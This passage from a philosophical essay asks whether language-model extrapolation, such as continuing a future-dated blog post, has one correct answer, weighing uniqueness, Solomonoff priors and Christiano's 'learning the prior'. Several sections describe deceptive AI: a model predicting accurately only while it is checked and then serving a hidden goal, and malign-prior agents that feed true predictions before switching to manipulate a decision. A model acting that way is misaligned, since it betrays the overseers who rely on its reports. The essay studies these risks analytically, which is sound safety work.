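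But the limit applies to the total, so all 1,000 bits could fall on a single text, such as the first page with a date after 2022. We could require a "natural" machine, one that gives short programs to rules that people find simple. That seems sensible to me, but it again takes the prior from human habits, like Goodman's appeal to entrenchment. Wolpert makes a similar complaint about attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorems in this way. He says they simply assume a prior that favours short programs. Solomonoff was open about this element of choice, and a 2009 abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* lists "subjectivity" among the properties of his method, alongside its completeness.

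### What more data can settle

A common reply is that priors stop mattering as data accumulate. Suppose Ana gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, Ben gives it 0.1, and every new observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After ten observations, each person's odds have risen by a factor of 1,024. Ana's probability is then 0.9999 and Ben's is 0.991, so for most purposes they agree.

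This result requires that neither person starts with a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, and that the observations are more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The second condition fails when Ana and Ben disagree about the two rules for dates. Every text from 2022 or earlier has the same probability under both rules, so a trillion tokens of such text leave them at 0.9 and 0.1. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. If two people agree about which events have probability zero and keep seeing the same data, then with probability 1 their probabilities for all future events eventually become as close as we like. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it assumes that data keep arriving. Ana and Ben will settle their dispute about dates when they see pages from 2027, but a model has to answer with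 the corpus it has.

### One rational answer or several

One of these priors might still be the rational one, even though data do not select it. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), calls people epistemic peers if they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information. He asks whether peers who have shared all their evidence can disagree and both be reasonable. He accepts that people with different evidence can reasonably disagree. In his example, Early hears a forecast of rain at six o'clock and goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. The next morning they reasonably disagree about the weather. Once Late tells Early about the revision, it is harder to see how they could reasonably go on disagreeing.

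Feldman concluded that a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions, and at most one attitude towards any proposition. This is known as the Uniqueness Thesis. Roger White defended a slightly stronger version in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005), that there is exactly one rational attitude. Permissivists, including Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield, disagree and hold that some bodies of evidence allow several.

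*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* represents the thesis as a function that takes a body of evidence and a proposition and returns a single attitude. If attitudes are exact probabilities, this is what Treutlein's intuition requires. Applying the function to a corpus and each proposition about an unseen post would give the right distribution over that post, but only for that corpus. A colleague who knows what Christiano is working on has more evidence, as Late did, and should have a different distribution.

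However, philosophers often state the thesis for just three attitudes: believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement. In this form it offers a language model very little guidance. A sensible person asked whether the next post will be about research methods would presumably suspend judgement, but a model cannot sample a post from a suspended judgement. Someone who thinks there is a single correct distribution therefore needs uniqueness to hold for exact probabilities, which in practice requires a single rational prior. If permissivism about probabilities is true, there may be a range of reasonable distributions over the next post, and two models could give different ones without either being mistaken.

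White's best-known argument against permissivism is that it makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits both believing something and believing its opposite, then weighing the evidence carefully seems no better than taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, since either way one ends up with a permitted belief. Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which they have reason to think lead to the truth. For them the pill is worse, because it may produce the belief that their standards count against. Brueckner and Bundy, in *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, reconstruct White's arguments in detail and conclude that they fail.

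I find Schoenfield's reply persuasive for people, but it applies poorly to neural networks. A network's inductive bias depends partly on random starting values. If two training runs on the same corpus extrapolate differently because of those values, White's pill is almost a literal description of what happened. To use Schoenfield's defence, developers would have to choose the bias for reasons they themselves accept.

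Kelly has a different argument, which he takes from William James. People want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and they can reasonably differ in how much they care about each. This may explain why a cautious person suspends judgement where a bolder one believes. The argument seems less relevant to language models, because cross-entropy already fixes how heavily it penalises a confident error. Under that loss, a model always does best by its own lights if it reports its own probability, so any remaining disagreement has to come from the priors.

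The main question is therefore whether different priors can be equally reasonable. Feldman denies that they can, and holds that people's starting points must also be supported by shared evidence. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that people with different starting points usually disagree about what the evidence is and how much weight it deserves, so they cannot share evidence for a starting point in the way they share other evidence. In Bayesian terms, assessing the evidence for a prior would take another prior. *Plausible Permissivism* argues more generally that each of the usual motivations for uniqueness either misunderstands permissivism or assumes what it is meant to show.

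The view that only one exact probability is correct seems hard to defend to me. Nobody has described a prior that would explain why a post about forecasts deserves 0.50 rather than 0.51, and the most developed candidate, Solomonoff's, gives a number only after somebody has chosen a universal Turing machine. Some answers would still be wrong on every sensible prior, such as a 50% chance of a soup recipe. A researcher who wants draft posts can accept any probability from 0.50 to 0.63 for forecasts. So a reasonable range is often enough, as long as it stays narrow once we condition on the prompt.

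### When the prompt is very unlikely

It may not stay narrow. Suppose Ana and Ben each assign probabilities to the subject of Christiano's next post. They agree about every ordinary subject, and they agree that the chance of a post announcing a complete solution to the alignment problem is one in a million. Ana thinks he would be very unlikely to joke about this, so such a post would probably be sincere. Ben thinks the problem is so hard that the post would probably be an April Fool's joke. The prompt is an opening line that announces a complete solution. All the numbers are invented.

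| Post | Ana | Ben | Ana, given the prompt | Ben, given the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research methods | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasts or news | 0.399999 | 0.399999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere announcement of a solution | 0.0000009 | 0.0000001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Joke announcement of a solution | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before the prompt, their probabilities for any event differ by less than one in a million. After it, Ana expects a technical argument and Ben expects a punchline. They could not have foreseen this disagreement from existing posts. If Ana's numbers are the true frequencies, Ben's log loss is on average 2.5 millionths of a bit per post higher than hers, so it would take about 400,000 posts to provide one bit of evidence for her predictions over his.

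In general, if two people's probabilities for any event differ by at most ε, their probabilities given a condition can differ by at most ε/c, where c is the probability of the condition, or the larger of their two values if they disagree. In the example, ε is 0.0000008 and c is 0.000001, so the limit is 0.8, which equals the gap between Ana's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. For a condition with a probability of one in ten, the same ε would allow a gap of only 0.000008.

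Treutlein made this point informally in 2022. He was discussing a prompt for a textbook on solving the alignment problem, written a hundred years from now in a world where researchers had succeeded. He wrote that conditioning on something so unlikely leaves a small set of possible worlds, so slight inaccuracies in the model's distribution might have a large effect. He also described a prompt as using bits to move the model away from its prior. A condition with a probability of one in a million uses about 20 bits. Partly for this reason, he preferred to use a model step by step, with prompts close to its training distribution, instead of asking for the textbook directly.

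His remark needs a qualification, because a low probability is not dangerous in itself. Any particular opening paragraph has a probability far below one in a million, yet language models continue ordinary paragraphs sensibly. The result of conditioning depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the remaining explanations. If Ana's and Ben's probabilities for each explanation were within 10% of each other, their odds after the prompt would be within about 21%, however unlikely the prompt was. Their odds end up far apart because they differ by a factor of nine on both remaining explanations. For an ordinary post, Christiano's earlier writing keeps such ratios within fairly tight limits. For a post from 2027, about half of the probability in the earlier example went to a subject that nobody had named in 2022, and two careful people could easily assign probabilities that differ by a factor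 of nine to what that subject would be.

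## The view that a trained model only continues its corpus

One commenter under Treutlein's post doubted that a trained model would treat a prompt dated 2027 as a question about 2027, as both views so far assume. The commenter was sure that someone on the same site had already written an essay as a blog post from five years in the future, and a quick search found something close, a writing game in which people invent encyclopedia articles from later decades. The commenter argued that because the corpus already contains people pretending to write from the future, the most likely continuation of a future-dated prompt is more pretence, and asked why anyone should instead expect text from far outside the training distribution.

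The commenter was objecting to Treutlein's most ambitious prompt, for an alignment textbook from a hundred years ahead, but the objection applies equally to a Christiano post from 2027. It also applies to models that sample from the distribution of likely texts instead of returning the single most likely one. If nearly every future-dated text in the corpus is a pretence, a model that samples in the same proportions will produce a pretence nearly every time.

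*Wikipedia articles from the future* proposes the game as a way to speculate with less work than a researched argument or a full story would take, and examples of it suggest what such text contains. One entry, in *English spelling*, is a copy of the Wikipedia article on same-sex marriage in the United States, lightly edited to describe marriages of more than two people on the assumption that the law runs 50 years behind. Another contributor had designed a 2033 cover for a German computer magazine by extrapolating its price, frequency and number of headlines. A model that continued a 2027 prompt this way would write 2022 alignment research with a later date and some adjusted numbers. The result could still have value as a forecast, like the work of a careful writer who pretends to be in 2027, but it would contain only what someone could think of in 2022.

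The commenter's second reason for pessimism was that even a model that took the date at face value might lack the skill to write what a researcher in 2027 would know. Minerva, a Google language model with additional training on mathematical and scientific text, had just reached about 50% on competition problems for high-school students. The commenter found this shocking, but thought it worked partly because the training text contained many examples of good reasoning and few of bad reasoning. Alignment has no equivalent, which would be a couple of billion tokens of people completely solving closely related problems. The commenter dismissed the idea that the Alignment Forum, where Treutlein's post appeared, could fill that role.

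Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text probably won't produce a textbook from the future. He thought it might still work if developers also trained the model to condition on observations, and if the model was very powerful and actually treated those observations as true. He accepted that even his preferred step-by-step approach could fail if alignment requires genius-level insights and the training data contain too few examples of them. He also thought superhuman reasoning might sometimes help a model even when it only models human writing, but the commenter disagreed.

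### Genuine future text against pretence

The objection about dates is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose that out of every million documents a model considers possible, ten are pretences, written by 2022 but dated 2027. Let g be the number per million that people really write in 2027 and date correctly. Nearly all the others are ordinary documents with earlier dates, and a heading dated 2027 rules those out. What remains is

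P(genuine | heading) = g / (g + 10)

The result depends entirely on g. The table's third column uses the invented figures from the earlier example, where a subject nobody had named in 2022 had probability 0.51 if collection continued to 2027 and 0 if every page was a pretence.

| Genuine 2027 pages per million (g) | Probability that the page is genuine, given its date | Probability of a subject unnamed in 2022 | Probability that the page is genuine, given its date and opening |
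|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

A date in a prompt is weak evidence in a particular sense. It is excellent evidence against an ordinary post from 2022. Between a genuine page from 2027 and a pretence it is no evidence at all, because both carry the date, and the odds between them stay at g to 10. Typing a date costs a pretender nothing. More elaborate signs help only if pretenders seldom produce them, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that even metadata such as a web address is one more observation, which somebody could fake or mislabel. (Date labels that developers attach themselves are a possible remedy.)

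The rest of the prompt usually lowers the odds of a genuine page further, because a researcher writing in 2022 can't mention anything that happened later. Suppose 80% of pretences but only 20% of genuine pages open with a paragraph that refers to nothing newer than 2022. An opening like that divides the odds of a genuine page by four, which gives the figures in the last column. The researcher could add invented events to make the prompt look more like 2027, but pretenders do that too.

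There is a fairly good argument that training would produce a tiny value of g. Suppose the corpus has 100 million documents, of which a thousand are dated 2027, and all thousand are pretences. A model that gave each of these an even chance of being genuine would put half its probability on text that a real 2027 might contain. Its loss would be up to one bit higher per document, or up to 1,000 bits higher in total, than that of a model that treated them all as pretences.

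But 1,000 bits over 100 million documents is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per document, and a network may not respond to such a small incentive. In the corpus, genuine pages from any year well before collection, such as 2015, also vastly outnumber older pages falsely dated to that year. A model that extended this pattern to 2027 would have a large g, the opposite of what the incentive favours. Hubinger and colleagues treat the time of collection as a hidden variable that the model must estimate, and they concede that a model with data only from past times may not generalise to future ones. Experiments on dated text and on vintage models, whose training text all comes from before a chosen date, test this generalisation more directly than any argument about g.

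### Asking for a document that nobody has written

A prompt can raise the same difficulty without a date. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which called for a document that nobody could yet write. The model replied that there was no single solution. The commenter would have expected this, because a document with that title would have read much the same at the time. The model also wrote an introduction under the name of Christiano's organisation that claimed a solution, but even that could have been written by a person in 2022 who hadn't solved anything.

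But the example doesn't count against the view that the world determines a right answer. An excellent forecaster who saw only that title in 2022 would also have expected an article about why no solution existed, or a false claim to have one, since both are far more common than real solutions. The two views can be tested against each other only where genuine future text would differ from a present-day imitation of it, and where someone can later check which of them the model's output resembles.

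Treutlein noticed a further problem, which remains even if a model fully accepts the premise. A model conditioned on a world where researchers have solved alignment may describe a world where alignment turned out to be easy. Its textbook would then be a genuine textbook from that world but no help in ours.

### Why prediction can demand more than writing

Continuing a corpus can require a model to infer things that the people who wrote it didn't have to, although the claim that a model "only" continues its corpus suggests otherwise. Treutlein gave the example of a journalist writing about an event. The journalist usually has sources, but a model that receives only the headline has to infer what the sources contained, by conditioning a prior over worlds on the event in the headline. The model therefore has an incentive to make this inference as well as possible, in addition to modelling what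 was on the journalist's mind.

A model can lower its loss on a text by using knowledge that the writer never used. Suppose a headline announces that a central bank has raised interest rates, and the article will give the rise as either a quarter or half of a percentage point. The journalist copies the figure from a press release, which requires no economics. A model with no knowledge of the economy gives each figure a probability of 0.5, so its loss at that point in the article is 1 bit. A model that uses inflation and earlier decisions to give a quarter-point rise a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.47 bits, if that probability is accurate.

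Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list multiplied 89 by 97 and wrote down 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. No known method for doing this is practical when the primes are large. Similarly, researchers write a results section after running the experiment, but the model has to predict what they found. Writers can also spend days on a passage that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

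Yudkowsky also uses the example of human error. An observer must know a person very well to predict which mistakes they will make, though the person needs no such knowledge to make them. An actress who plays that person and reproduces the mistakes correctly isn't necessarily as error-prone. His most extreme case is a person who makes up nonsense words on the spot. The speaker can say anything at all, but a predictor would need an extraordinarily detailed understanding of the speaker to give the next word a 20% probability. He concludes that the training task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* applies the same observation to the common belief that a model can't be smarter than the smartest people in its corpus.

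In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal imagined a model trained on every human chess game and no computer games. However well it understood the strongest human players, titotal argued, it would learn to play human chess and would lose badly to a chess engine. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, he suggested, one could tell a good enough model that White wins and get better moves than any human makes. This proposal has the same weakness that Treutlein found in prompting for a world where alignment is solved. White can win because White plays brilliantly or because Black blunders, and blunders are common in human games. To get brilliant moves reliably, one would have to condition on White beating an opponent who rarely blunders, and human records contain few such games.

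### What the incentive leaves open

These arguments show that the loss function keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, because some of the remaining loss comes from facts that a better predictor could infer. They don't show that training will produce such a predictor. Jan Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky, wrote that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward. The human equivalent of a loss function leads some people to try to predict lottery numbers. Perfect success would take superhuman powers, but we learn almost nothing about people from that.

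Kulveit emphasised that a model has limited computation and has to use it where it lowers the loss most. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. The way to predict a systematic error with the least computation may be to run the same faulty process that produced it, in which case the predictor is also an imitator. Random errors are about as hard to predict as a lottery, so trying to predict them would waste computation. On this account, whether a model thinks like a human depends on its architecture and its limits, and may vary from one kind of text to another.

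Christiano, whose unwritten posts are the example throughout, also agreed in his reply that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction meant little for models so far from achieving it. He compared the task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's encrypted move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a player can win a third of the games without doing anything impressive.

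He also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to help it predict people, or does it by predicting how people think. He suggested testing this by comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person reasoning step by step about the story would conclude. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that people have written down. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects. Models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought that imitating human reasoning was the most useful approach for most economically valuable tasks. To the extent that he is right, the commenter's point about Minerva holds for base models, since a model can copy only the kinds of reasoning that its corpus demonstrates.

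This view holds less well for the models people use now. One review under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that the title makes a claim about what models are, while the argument concerns only the task they train on. The reviewer adds that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only on human text were of mainly theoretical interest, because developers were also using synthetic data, human feedback and other methods. These methods can produce reasoning that nobody demonstrated in the model's corpus. But rewarding good reasoning doesn't give the model any text from 2027, so it does little to answer the objection about dates.

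Greater predictive ability doesn't answer that objection either, and could strengthen it. A passage from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, describes the objective of this kind of training as ideal Bayesian inference with the training distribution as the prior. A model closer to this ideal would be better at inferring who wrote a prompt and when. It might detect faint signs that a researcher in 2022 wrote the supposed post from 2027, such as a phrase that was about to go out of fashion. If those signs were a thousand times as common in fake pages as in genuine ones, the 0.99 in the last row of the table would fall to about 0.09.

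## The view that a network's prior is wrong and should be replaced

When two ways of reading future dates fit a corpus equally well, inductive bias determines which one a network learns. In his 2020 essay *Better priors as a safety problem*, Paul Christiano argued that developers should not accept whichever one the network learns by default. He described ordinary training as using a prior that nobody endorses. The result depends on details of the optimisation, such as a preference for small parameters or for whatever training reaches most easily. Christiano saw no reason to expect these details to reproduce the beliefs of a careful person who had absorbed the same data.

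He therefore agrees that a corpus does not determine how to extrapolate from it. But he thinks people already have a better prior than the network's, and that the task is to get a model to use theirs. He decided that a poor prior is a safety problem as well as a waste of data, because a model can fit everything people are able to check and still go badly wrong elsewhere. He was unsure at first because, if everyone uses neural networks, a poor prior might handicap safe and unsafe systems equally.

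### Good predictions for the wrong reason

Suppose experts have judged ten thousand plans for keeping an AI system under control, and every verdict was correct. Developers train a model on these verdicts and then give it a plan with a flaw too subtle for any expert to notice. The model will reject this plan if it has learned to report whether a plan would work, but approve it if it has learned to report what the experts would say. Both rules give the same answers on all the training examples, so the loss does not distinguish them.

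*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a commentary on Christiano's idea, explains that a network might favour the rule about experts because that rule involves only information that people can check, so it may be simpler than a rule about what is true. Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with Christiano at OpenAI, similarly warns in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) that a model might give the human-like answer even when it has the knowledge to give a better one.

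When a base model continues a post by Christiano, the human-like answer is correct because a real post would contain his mistakes. Reproducing those mistakes becomes a problem when a researcher reads the model's post to find out whether a plan works.

Training could also produce a model that predicts well as a means to some unrelated goal. If the model understands that developers will modify it whenever it predicts badly, it has a reason to predict well for as long as they can check its predictions. Once they can't, it may give whatever answers serve its goal. Christiano connects this to the prior because many goals would lead to good predictions during training, and some may be simpler to encode than the goal of predicting accurately.

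### How a malign hypothesis could win

Christiano developed this worry most fully for the Solomonoff prior, which gives every program a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. A malign hypothesis here is a program that reproduces all past data because agents inside it supply the predictions, which they will later change for their own ends. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains step by step why such a strange hypothesis might receive a large share of the weight.

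Xu begins with an invented programming language in which a programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The language also has a command, "exec", which runs ordinary Python code given to it in quotation marks. Typing that command takes 44 characters, including its brackets and quotation marks. A program with 500 letters in its commands would need 4,500 extra characters if written directly, so the shortest version uses "exec" to run ordinary Python instead. If the invented language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it. The shortest description of something can therefore rely on an unexpected intermediary, in which case it takes on the intermediary's properties.

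Suppose we use the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then finds the person's typing in it. The second may be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions could be simpler to describe than one person, and the prior does not penalise long running times. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

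A program that simulates a universe with inhabitants may be very short. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can produce complicated patterns. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in some languages. He guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop needs about 8 more bytes, and a rule for reading output from one cell another 2. The total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The guess about the starting pattern is by far the least certain of these numbers, since nobody has seen intelligent life arise in the Game of Life.

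If agents with goals arose there, they might spread, discover that their universe has simple laws, and realise that a program for it would carry weight in somebody else's Solomonoff prior. They could then find the places in their universe that are simplest to read data from, and take control of them. They would send accurate predictions for a long time so that their program continued to fit the data. When someone relied on the prior for an important decision, the agents would send a prediction chosen to influence that decision.

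An honest program can make the same predictions, so the malign one needs an advantage. According to Xu, the advantage is that it needs fewer bits to specify which data to predict. An honest program has to pick out one person's typing from everything that happens in a universe. The agents can skip most of the possibilities, because they care only about people who make important decisions with a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases lets the agents concentrate their predictions by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which saves 30 to 40 bits of program length.

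Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The program specifies only a universe and a place to read from, and the universe's inhabitants come up with the plan to switch. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on what those inhabitants would want and be able to do.

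One doubt is that a program's inhabitants cannot see which cells someone outside is reading, so they could not tell whether an action changed the output, let alone in which direction. Christiano answers that they could try many places at once using few resources. Only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to read data from their universe would pick up their signals, but he thinks an even smaller fraction of the ways to read data from ours would pick out one particular camera.

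*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no one inside a program could run it or simulate anyone who did, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where people use it. A commenter replies that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it often takes less computing power than running it. That is a fair point about predictors in general, but whether it holds for the Solomonoff prior would depend on which approximation people used.

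### Whether the argument carries over to language models

Nobody trains language models by listing all programs, and a network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it could not simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. A malign hypothesis could enter a network only in abbreviated form, as an assumption about who controls the text. Treutlein suggested in 2022 that a model might treat every sufficiently intelligent writer on alignment as a secret saboteur, or treat its corpus as the output of a simulation whose operator may later change the text. Existing text is consistent with both assumptions. A model that predicts human writing must already represent goals and deception, so he thought a few more deceptive agents might make it only slightly more complex.

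One of his two replies to the worry is that the malign hypothesis loses much of its advantage when the data are text from many sources. In the Solomonoff argument, it gains by concentrating on a single stream of observations. A language model has to produce sensible continuations for every prompt, including recipes, court judgments and chess commentary, and an honest hypothesis and a malign one both have to include the information this requires. If singling out one stream had made the malign hypothesis 40 bits shorter, losing that advantage would reduce the odds in its favour by a factor of about a trillion. Treutlein said only that the malign hypothesis may incur the same complexity penalty as an aligned one.

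His other reply was that human concepts may be the simplest way to model human text. A model that used roughly the same concepts as the writers might be both shorter and faster than one that represented the world in some alien but more accurate way, because the second model would also need to translate its representation into what people write. If so, training on text should tend to produce a model that generalises in familiar ways.

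Treutlein then argued against this second reply himself. A model could share nearly all of our concepts and differ only in assuming that a few agents are trying to escape from a simulation. It would benefit from the same simplicity but still be malign. Human concepts are also sometimes less useful for prediction than a more accurate picture of the world, as in his example of the journalist and the headline.

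His preference for prompts close to the training distribution is also a precaution against malign hypotheses. If a model cannot distinguish a new prompt from a training example, it cannot behave differently on the new one. The precaution would fail if the model could reconstruct its own training from the corpus in enough detail to identify which texts would come later, though he doubted that a corpus contains enough information for that. It offers least protection in this example, because a heading dated 2027 is a very clear sign that the prompt did not come from a 2022 corpus.

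### Learning the prior

Christiano's remedy is to give the system a good enough prior from the start. In the Solomonoff argument, the agents gain influence over the predictions because they reason about the world better than the prior that contains them. If the prior already reflected that reasoning, a hypothesis that relied on agents would have no advantage. Christiano called his proposal for obtaining such a prior "learning the prior", and Barnes later called it "imitative generalisation".

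Suppose we have a set D of past cases with known answers, and want answers for a set D* of new cases that may differ systematically from the old ones. For instance, D might contain forecasts from recent years, and D* questions about the years ahead. If both sets were small, someone could study D and answer the questions in D* without a network. If only D* were large, people could study D and answer a random sample of D*, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. People would then do the extrapolation from old cases to new ones, and the network would generalise only between questions drawn from the same set, where a low average loss on some questions is evidence that it will do well on the others.

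The difficulty is that D may contain billions of examples, which nobody can read. Christiano therefore introduces a background text, Z, that summarises what D has to teach. It might contain methods for extending trends, facts about the world, and estimates of important quantities. The procedure looks for

Z* = the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every case x in D with its known answer y. Prior(Z) is the probability people give to the text being true before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to the answer y when they see the case x and take everything in Z as true. A person who judges these quantities needs to look at only one case at a time.

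People could not make billions of such judgements, so two networks learn to imitate them. One predicts how plausible people would find a text, and the other predicts which answers they would think follow from it. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts or answers is more likely, because giving probabilities directly would be hard. A search then tries different texts. As it reaches new ones, people judge more examples and developers retrain both networks, so that neither has to make predictions about texts unlike those it was trained on. When the search ends, people use Z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*, and a final network trained to imitate their answers answers the rest.

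The two rules about dates make a small example. Suppose D contains 1,000 pages collected by the end of 2022. Of these, 990 have honest dates, and 10 have dates after 2022 and are pretences. Each case x is a page's heading with its day of collection, and the answer y is "honest" or "pretence". The search considers three background texts:

- A: People date their pages honestly, but a date later than the day of collection is a pretence.
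- B: People date their pages honestly, but a date after 2022 is a pretence.
- C: People date their pages honestly.

Someone who accepts a text assigns 99% probability to the answer it implies. The probabilities people assign to the texts themselves are invented, and the scores are base-2 logarithms.

| Text | Prior(Z) | Log prior | Log probability of the 1,000 answers | Total | Probability that a page dated 2027 and collected in 2028 is honest |
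|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | −3 | −14.5 | −17.5 | 0.99 |
| B | 1/1,024 | −10 | −14.5 | −24.5 | 0.01 |
| C | 1/2 | −1 | −80.8 | −81.8 | 0.99 |

People find C the most plausible text before they see any data, but it fits the ten pretences much worse than A or B. A and B fit the data equally well, but people find a special rule about 2022 odd, which favours A by 7 bits, or 128 to 1.

These totals follow Bayes' rule, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the prior by the probability of the data. Z* is therefore the text that a person would consider most probable after learning from all of D. This assumes that, once someone accepts Z, the answer to one case tells them nothing more about another. Choosing a single text also discards less probable alternatives, such as B, which still has a small chance of being true. Christiano wanted to avoid this by letting Z express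 uncertainty, for instance by stating that a quantity lies between 2 and 3. However, *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds his description ambiguous and argues that every concrete version so far amounts to picking the most probable text.

For a Christiano post from 2027, the procedure would look for a text that summarises what the corpus teaches about him, his field and the way research develops. People who had accepted that text would then judge which continuations were likely. A right answer therefore has a fairly clear meaning, as what people would predict if they had absorbed all the data. But the answer depends on which people make the prediction. Ana and Ben, who disagreed about whether an announced solution to alignment would be sincere, might well agree on the text and still give opposite answers to that prompt. So the scheme replaces an accidental prior with one that somebody can defend,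 but doesn't show that it is the only reasonable one. The scheme also would not supply the name of a subject that nobody had thought of in 2022.

A commenter under Christiano's proposal asked whether it only moves the problem to the final network, which still has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that networks do well when their training and test cases come from the same distribution, and that people can label as many cases from D* as necessary. Another commenter pointed out that this guarantees good behaviour only on average. Suppose a network trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no such answer during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted the point but considered rare failures a separate problem, which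 developers could address with other methods once they had correct labels for the new cases.

### When the background text is too long to read

If Z held only a few pages of background, the predictions would be no better than a well-briefed person's. Christiano noted that they might be worse than those of someone who had practised on the data for years. To match an ordinary network, Z would have to contain far more than anyone can read, perhaps a library's worth.

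He proposed using two existing ideas to deal with this. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to reach the combined answer directly. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They could argue about what to predict in some case if everything in Z were true, citing only the passages that support their arguments. The judge would then have to read only those passages.

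Nobody would have to write the library out, because another network could produce parts of it on request, for example by returning the word at any position. Christiano preferred a structure in which each passage points to slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read. If every passage pointed to ten others, there would be a trillion passages twelve steps down, but a reader who followed one line of explanation would see only about a dozen.

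In 2020 he was hopeful about this, but he called the post far from a convincing argument that it could work. About a year later, he wrote that he had generally moved away from the idea of a vast text that a network condenses, and now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network trained on the same data.

### Cost and lost knowledge

For the scheme to compete with ordinary training, finding Z has to be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly. Ordinary training can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, but the same method can't be applied directly to a text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose background texts and training a model to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search. But this adds another model and more human labour to a procedure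 that already relies heavily on both. A developer who cared only about average accuracy would have little reason to use the scheme.

Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that words may not convey certain kinds of knowledge at any reasonable length. Her main example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow, so a network may learn to recognise the snow instead of the dog, as with the birds and cars earlier. A background text describing a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog would avoid the mistake, because people find that description much more plausible than one about snow. But people recognise dogs largely by sight, and learn breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions. For something like protein folding, where human perception is no help, it isn't clear what the text could contain.

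Her alternative is to make Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, and to have the search adjust the notes and the network together. She imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. If Z were only text, they would need instructions for working out edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but an annotated network would let them read that the parts for pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail were active, and answer "husky". Much of the computation could stay unexplained, as long as the notes on its results were correct.

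The notes could also be false. If the search labelled a snow detector "husky detector", the notes would fit the training photographs just as well. Barnes relies on Prior(Z) to exclude such notes. Someone inspecting the network would see that the supposed husky detector responded to snow and ignored ears and coat, and would judge the notes implausible. This works when people know how a label should depend on simpler features. They may not know this in unfamiliar subjects, where a model's knowledge would be most valuable.

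This version of Z is close to Microscope AI, a proposal in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network on the task. According to Barnes, the difference is that researchers using Microscope AI look for a readable account of a finished network, while those using imitative generalisation search among readable accounts from the start. Both methods fail if no such account exists. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to resemble the weights of an ordinary network, as Christiano came to think, imitative generalisation may become a version of Microscope AI. Some of what the network has learned would then probably remain unreadable, and developers would have to choose between doing without that knowledge and relying on the network's own prior for it.

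### Whether people can judge a large Z

Using a large Z to answer one question may be manageable, because only a small part of Z is relevant. Judging whether all of Z is plausible is much harder. The commentary examines a case that Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed in 2022, in which a network can output a great many statements and Prior(Z) is the probability that they are all true.

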